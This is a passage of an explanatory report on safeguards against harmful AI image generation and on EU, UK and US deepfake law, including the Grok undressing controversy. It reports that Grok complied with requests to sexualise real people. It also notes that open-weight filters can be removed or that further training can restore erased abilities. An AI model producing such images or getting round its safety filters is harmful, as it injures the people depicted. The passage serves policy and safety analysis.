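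A prompt that combines two harms may still be a problem, because the program guards against only one of them at any step. A developer who adds hate to the list of blocked subjects should also test the blocking of nudity again, and an average over all harms could hide a change in that result.

### Changing only part of the picture

Several methods reportedly lose little image quality because they alter only the region that looks harmful. Yu and Moon's SP-Guard uses the first ten of 50 steps to estimate how closely the prompt resembles a harmful text, then sets the strength of steering based on that estimate. It steers only the values in the picture that the harmful text affects most. On one set of adversarial prompts, it cut the unsafe rate from 78.5 to 25.5 percent, while FID on harmless prompts rose only from 19.4 to 20.8. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion left 33.8 percent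 unsafe on that set and raised FID to 33.9, although it was slightly safer than SP-Guard on the other three sets.

*SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a small module that marks unsafe regions while the picture forms and replaces the prompt's influence there with a safer version. On a standard set of risky prompts, a nudity detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 586 to 55. On ordinary captions, CLIPScore fell from 31.5 to 31.3 and FID rose from 14.9 to 15.2.

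*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) redraws unsafe regions of a picture. A detector checks the picture near the end of generation. If it finds nudity or violence, a second model paints five alternatives for that area. The program accepts the best one only if it is safer than the original and passes checks on quality and match with the prompt. Two automatic measures of fidelity stayed within 0.05 of their original values.

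These scores could easily have missed a loss of fidelity. Zhang, Xie and colleagues measured fidelity only with FID and CLIPScore. In their comparison, MACE had a better FID than the unmodified model, 13.4 against 14.9, yet MACE lost three-quarters of its two-object pictures in the GenEval test. Yu and Moon also used LPIPS, which compares each picture with the one the original model would have made and is more sensitive to small changes. But they applied it to harmful prompts, where the picture is supposed to change somewhat, and LPIPS can't distinguish an intended change, such as an added shirt, from an unintended one, such as a missing cup. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their repairs can make a picture drift from the prompt in ways their checks don't reliably detect, especially when the prompt specifies a detailed composition.

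There is still good reason to expect region-level methods to reduce prompt faithfulness less. GuardPaint leaves a picture unchanged if its detector finds nothing, so the loss on ordinary prompts depends mainly on false alarms. In a test, the detector correctly passed 97 percent of safe pictures. The developers could settle the question by running TIFA or GenEval 2 with and without the safeguard, adding prompts about swimmers, butchers' shops and other harmless subjects that involve skin or blood.

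The approach works only when the harm is in a specific part of the picture. GuardPaint's detector has three labels: safe, nudity and violence. In the fake picture of a classmate taking money from a till, no part shows nudity or violence, and redrawing the hand would help only if the program could detect that the theft never happened. The detector also missed 22 percent of the nude pictures in its test.

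### When anyone can download the weights

The methods that reduce fidelity the least mostly add to the model without changing it. PromptSafe's gate, steering and region repair all run alongside the original network, which can still generate everything it could before. A company that hosts the model can make sure these additions run, but once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the additions out, just as they can leave out a filter.

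Data filtering, erasure and encoder training are more robust because they change the model's weights. But further training can restore a removed ability, sometimes by accident, as happened when Friedrich and colleagues trained their filtered model further on harmless pictures. A developer who releases a safer version also can't withdraw copies of the old one that people already have.

The ability to depict a particular real person is even harder to remove. A developer could stop a film star's name from producing the star's face, but an unknown person has no name in the model to erase, and anyone with enough photographs of that person can teach an open model their face. The usual technique, called LoRA, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that adjusts their effect. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), this can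 take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Hawkins and colleagues counted such models on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, up to December 2024. On Civitai, creators had labelled 34,439 models "Celebrity", nearly all meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. These counts don't show how many people used the models or how many pictures they made, because one person may download many models and use each to make any number of pictures.

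The researchers examined 15,349 reasonably popular models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on both sites and found 2,083 made to depict real people. Of these, 96 percent depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 46 depicted women in film and television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. The label "celebrity" was used loosely, since one woman had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

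It is less clear how many of the models people used for sexual pictures. Creators had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent "nude". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid the "nude" tag. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures and relied on names, tags and descriptions, which can show what creators advertised but not how people used the models.

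The release of a better open model seems to have increased the supply of celebrity models. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44 percent of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Across the whole period, real people accounted for 29 percent of the Flux models examined and 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion ones. Flux appealed to people making models of real people for much the same reasons it appealed to everyone else, because it produced better pictures and was easy to adapt.

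### What hosting sites can do

Hosting sites can remove models, though they can't control what people do with copies. Hawkins and colleagues found that Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, yet it hosted 197 of the 2,083 models of real people, none of which mentioned consent. Civitai's rules covered the pictures on its pages more clearly than the models, so a creator could offer a model of a real woman as long as the sample pictures weren't sexual.

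Stricter enforcement seems to work when a site attempts it. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual abuse imagery of children. Banning the most active creators of celebrity models would have achieved less, because uploads were spread across 2,804 creators, about half of whom had uploaded only one model. One account had uploaded 975, but that was under 3 percent of the total.

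Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would no longer allow models or pictures of real people, so the count describes the site before the ban. A new count using the same method would show whether the models disappeared, were relabelled or moved elsewhere. The ban doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

Such a count would also miss a change in how people make these pictures. In 2024, depicting a particular woman's face often required a model trained on her photographs, but a current image editor can work from one reference photograph without training. Most of the Hugging Face editing models that AI Forensics tested could already undress people, so either their developers had never removed the ability or someone had trained it back in.

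## Where do companies and lawmakers draw the line?

Hosting sites such as Civitai choose which models to carry, and companies choose which pictures their generators may make. For years, most laws on sexual deepfakes applied to the people who shared them and the platforms where they appeared. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned some of the tools that make them.

### Four requests under five sets of rules

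OpenAI, Google, xAI, the image company Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of some FLUX models, have different rules for satirical pictures of politicians, mild edits to private people's photographs, nude pictures of invented adults and violent news scenes. Most of the rules compared here date from 2024 and 2025, and some may have changed since, because companies revise them often.

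OpenAI, Google, Midjourney, xAI and Black Forest Labs all leave room for political satire. OpenAI's March 2025 rules allowed pictures of adult public figures unless the person had opted out. Google's general policy on generative AI from December 2024 prohibited impersonation meant to deceive, which does not cover an obvious caricature. Midjourney prohibited pictures for political campaigns, so a caricature might be acceptable on a personal blog but not on a candidate's leaflet. xAI and Black Forest Labs relied mainly on general bans on illegal use.

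All of them accepted mild edits, such as putting a colleague in front of the Eiffel Tower. Edits to clothing are harder to judge. xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but a picture of someone in a bikini isn't clearly pornographic. In January 2026, X stopped Grok's public account from making edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

The companies disagree most about nudity. Musk said in January that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film. Midjourney banned adult content, and OpenAI blocked sexual pictures. Google banned material made for pornography or sexual gratification but allowed educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions. Black Forest Labs' licence for its open FLUX.1 model prohibited illegal pornography and intimate pictures made without consent, but not legal nudes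 of invented people.

Midjourney banned gore, and Google told users that Gemini should not show gratuitous bloodshed. OpenAI allowed violence in fiction but not some realistic gore, so it may restrict wounds in a news scene more than the same wounds in a comic. That distinction is defensible because a realistic generated picture of a massacre can easily pass for a real news photograph. xAI had no comparable rule against gore.

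These rules also differ in who applies them. Four of the companies run their generators on their own computers and can block a request. Black Forest Labs can block requests only on its paid service. Its 2025 licence for an open photo-editing model required users to filter or review the pictures they made, but the company can't watch what people do with a downloaded copy.

### Specific harms or illegal requests?

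In a March 2025 blog post, Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained that the company was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects towards preventing specific real-world harms. She argued that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what everyone else may create. Refusals also have a downside that is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the lesson or joke that a user gave up on. OpenAI offered public figures an opt-out partly because it did not want to judge who was important enough to need protection.

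The people in the pictures had no say in this trade-off. A president's staff can arrange an opt-out, but a town councillor may never learn that one exists. The system also needs better judgement to apply a narrower rule. A ban on editing photographs of other people would stop a fake picture of a classmate taking money from a shop till, whereas a system that looks for specific harms has to recognise the false accusation in an ordinary scene. The broad ban would also block edits for birthday cards and family albums, which is a good reason not to adopt it, but the classmate is harmed when the narrower rule fails.

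xAI drew its line mainly at the law. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's statement from the start of January, which warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences. X promised to treat them like people who upload such content.

This approach has serious arguments in its favor. Sexual pictures of invented adults are legal in many countries, and elected lawmakers have a better claim than a company to decide what adults may look at. The person who asks for an abusive picture is also more obviously to blame than the firm whose software makes it. Competition also helps, because a user who finds ChatGPT prudish can use another generator.

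But a user can be penalized only after the picture exists, and only if someone identifies the person behind the account. The law also didn't cover every case. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already illegal in the UK, but creating or requesting one became unlawful only on 6 February, according to the British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026). When X issued its warning, that rule did not yet apply to a Briton who asked Grok for such a picture of an adult and kept it private.

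Tying the safeguard to local law caused a similar problem. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) describes reports that Musk would stop Grok from making revealing images in places where they were illegal. A woman in a country without such a law would get no protection, and a picture made there can still reach her colleagues in other countries.

The argument that companies will lose customers to competitors if they refuse requests is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT refused to undress people in images in January, and its image generator remains very popular. Refusing this kind of request evidently doesn't drive away most customers, though refusing many harmless ones might.

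### The maker, the platform and the tool

Laws on sexual deepfakes can place duties on the person who makes or shares a picture, on the platform that hosts it, or on the company that provides the tool. The EU, the UK and the United States divide these duties differently.

| | Person who makes or shares it | Platform that hosts it | Provider of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National criminal law; the AI Act ban for professional users | Digital Services Act: very large platforms must assess and reduce risks | AI Act ban since 2 December 2026 |
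| UK | Offence to share and, since 6 February 2026, to create or request | Online Safety Act: assess risks, prevent and remove illegal content | Data protection law; in February 2026 the Online Safety Act did not generally cover pictures made in a private chat |
| US, federal | Take It Down Act: offence to publish or threaten to publish | Take It Down Act: remove within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty under the Take It Down Act |

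President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Act immediately made it a crime to publish intimate pictures without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way to report them. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply.

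The deadline is short for content moderation, but it starts only once the victim has found and reported the picture. The Act also defines intimate pictures by nudity or sexual conduct, so it does not cover an ordinary bikini deepfake. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe, because the Act penalises them for leaving a reported picture up but not for wrongly taking one down.

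In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to remove such content quickly once they know about it. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

The British law was written for services where users interact with each other or search the web. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in February that the law does not generally apply to a picture that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. For pornographic pictures, the law only requires the service to check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for what Grok's public account posted, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app,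 which produced more explicit material.

Some laws protect a person's likeness in general, not only in intimate pictures. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers voices as well as faces. It also allows claims against people who distribute software whose main purpose is to copy someone's likeness or voice without permission. A specialised cloning tool might meet that description, but a general photo editor would almost certainly not.

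### The EU's ban on undressing tools

Before this year, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes mostly through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the change, told Euronews (2026) that people had perceived "a lacuna in the law". The EU filled this gap with a regulation, dated 8 July, that amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

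The official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent to that particular result. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

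A company can break the ban in two ways. It can offer a system intended to make such material, as the undressing apps do. Or it can offer a general system that meets both of these conditions:

- its design or abilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
- it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

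In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, McNamara called this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps." That is accurate for a website whose only function is undressing people, but a general editor remains legal if its safeguards are good enough, however capable its underlying model is.

The explanatory notes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting how people can use the system, detecting abuse and responding to complaints. No single method is compulsory. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material.

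The main clause requires measures to "reliably prevent" abuse, while the notes allow measures that "sufficiently reduce" it. The difference matters because no filter catches everything. In EU law, such notes guide interpretation but can't override the main text, so regulators and courts will have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still count as reliable.

The ban covers less than the controversy that prompted it. "Intimate parts" include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, but the notes exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that don't show these parts. Many of the bikini and underwear pictures from Grok's public account would therefore fall outside the ban, as would a picture of a woman without her hijab or of the classmate at the till.

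The ban doesn't affect three of the four requests. A violent news scene contains no intimate parts, an ordinary edit reveals none, and an invented adult isn't an identifiable person. For satire, the answer depends on how realistic the person looks. A cartoon of a naked minister is legal, but a lifelike nude of the same minister is illegal even if the scene is implausible, such as the minister riding a dragon.

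The text also allows medical simulations and tools for trying on clothes if they don't expose intimate parts or if the person consents. Brightening an existing intimate photograph or changing its background doesn't count as manipulation if the edit exposes nothing more.

Private users mostly face other laws, because the AI Act's ban on use applies to "deployers", meaning people who use a system professionally. It doesn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate for amusement, though national criminal law may. A separate directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing such deepfakes, and gives them until June 2027 to change their laws.

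*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), by a specialist in AI law, explains that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. The fines are a much greater threat to a large company with a general editor than to a small one that exists to undress people, but the authorities can also order a banned system off the market. On the day the ban took effect, a grace period also ended for older generators, whose providers must now mark AI-generated output in a form that software can read.

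NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban began, that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but enforcement was not ready either. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, a national regulator said before the ban began that the EU had not fully settled how national authorities and the European AI Office would share enforcement. The Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the closing date.

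### The cases against X and xAI

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It has since demanded documents and, according to Digital Policy Alert, planned an audit for February and March in which its researchers would use X and Grok through their own accounts. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and the related complaints.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator dropped the part about children's access to pornography for now because X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom made no finding on that part and can return to it. By mid-October it had not issued the provisional notice that must come before a final decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its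 worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to block the site.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The central question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, the Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features. The case was still open in early December.

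On 5 December 2025, the EU fined X €120 million under the DSA for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and other transparency failures, not for Grok's pictures (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

Two other inquiries, one British and one American, cover more than the social network. On 3 February the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating both X and xAI. It is asking, among other things, whether Grok's developers used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful pictures, so it can examine the tool itself, which Ofcom couldn't. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an article by the law firm CMS, says California began an inquiry in January.

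Private and state lawsuits focus on how xAI designed the tool. Since Ashley St. Clair's suit in January, several states have sued Musk's companies, and Virginia's complaint relies partly on Grok's instruction to "assume good intent". Other plaintiffs allege that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails". In a case the Guardian covered in September, plaintiffs allege that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. The companies dispute at least some of these allegations.

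American plaintiffs also face Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. xAI can argue that the user supplied the idea and the photograph. The plaintiffs can answer that Grok generated the naked body, so the company helped create the picture. The plaintiffs' argument seems better, because Grok added the part that makes the picture a sexual deepfake.

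### Were new rules necessary?

Suzanne Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones. The Act already required X to identify and reduce serious risks from its services. X published three annual risk reports. None assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

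The Commission had some warning as well. According to IT-Online, it asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts that summer. The surge in sexualised pictures came more than three months later. An order that autumn to assess Grok's image features might have prevented much of it, although the Commission couldn't have known that X would add an editing tool at the end of December.

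Enforcement has been slow in other cases too. The Commission took two years to fine X €120 million, in proceedings it opened in December 2023. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings, on scam advertisements, on 3 December 2026. If the Grok case moves at the same pace as Meta's, the Commission will reach preliminary findings around autumn 2028, when a generator released in January 2026 will probably be obsolete.

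However, faster enforcement of the DSA wouldn't have reached every tool. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that the DSA covers online platforms and search engines. It applies to Grok because Grok is part of X, but it may not apply to a separate website that undresses people in photos and returns the results privately. If someone later posts such a picture on a platform, the DSA helps get it removed, but the victim's classmates may already have copies.

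Vergnolle's argument is therefore right about X but doesn't fully account for undressing tools in general. The new ban fills a gap, but it will face the same delays unless national authorities have staff, powers and a clear division of work. The nine accessible sites are an easy first test because their purpose isn't in dispute and nobody has to measure how well their safeguards work.

### Can a law blame an editor for doing as it was told?

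A photo editor that removes a coat on request has followed the prompt faithfully, and a shop can use the same ability to show a shirt without the jacket over it. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, notes that sexual deepfakes also come from general-purpose software and calls for a ban on AI "that can be used" to make them. Taken literally, the ban would cover almost every capable open-weight image editor and any hosted one whose filters sometimes fail.

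The EU's regulation expressly allows companies to develop models that can generate abusive material, but holds them at fault if they release one without adequate safeguards. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that its model only did what the user asked, although following prompts is not itself an offence. The company's intentions also matter little once abuse is foreseeable, and after January 2026 no provider of an image editor could plausibly claim that it didn't expect requests to undress people.

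The word "reproducible" suggests a practical test. An investigator could take photographs of consenting adults, or pictures of invented people, and send a service several hundred plain requests to undress them. The ban's clause on child abuse material makes a similar allowance for authorised testing. If 300 requests produce no banned picture, the true failure rate is probably below 1 percent. If an editor complied with most requests for nudity, as Grok did with reporters' requests for provocative poses in January, the legal case against it would be straightforward.

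The "state of the art" standard also means comparing a provider's safeguards with those of its competitors. Three rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted, which shows that a company could refuse them without giving up image editing. The comparison also protects a provider whose filters occasionally fail against an unusual attack that defeats everyone's. But it would be a poor standard by itself because all the companies could become careless together, which is presumably why the notes also require evidence that the safeguards work.

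At a very large service, even a low failure rate can mean thousands of sexual deepfakes, so the duty to correct misuse matters more there. X announced a ban on revealing edits 16 days after introducing its editing feature. Under the new law, a regulator could ask why a company kept such a feature running for two weeks after people publicly reported the abuse.

Consent is hard to verify because the law requires it for the particular intimate picture, and an uploaded photograph doesn't show whether the person agreed. General permission to use someone's face, such as Sora users gave when they shared their likeness, wouldn't be enough. The simplest way to comply is to block all nudity involving uploaded photographs of people. Adult performers would lose a lawful use of the tool, but a company that wants to serve them can collect proof of consent.

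The greater danger is that companies block much more than the law covers. They risk a fine of 7 percent of their turnover for missing too many sexual deepfakes, but face no penalty under the ban for refusing a swimwear designer or a nurse who needs a picture of a wound dressing. The regulation justifies its limits on free expression on the grounds that the ban is "closely tailored", but companies don't have to tailor their filters as closely. The Commission could use its guidelines to ask providers what share of undressing requests succeed and what share of lawful edits their filters refuse.

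The test fits open-weight models least well. Someone who downloads an editor can often switch off its filter by changing a line of code, which doesn't seem to be a "significant technical modification". If regulators agree, a developer who relies on a removable filter has no adequate safeguard and would have to change the model itself before release. The notes allow regulators to consider how a developer released a system, including whether it was open source, when they judge later corrections. That is fair for copies the developer can't recall, but it doesn't excuse publishing the next version with the same ability.
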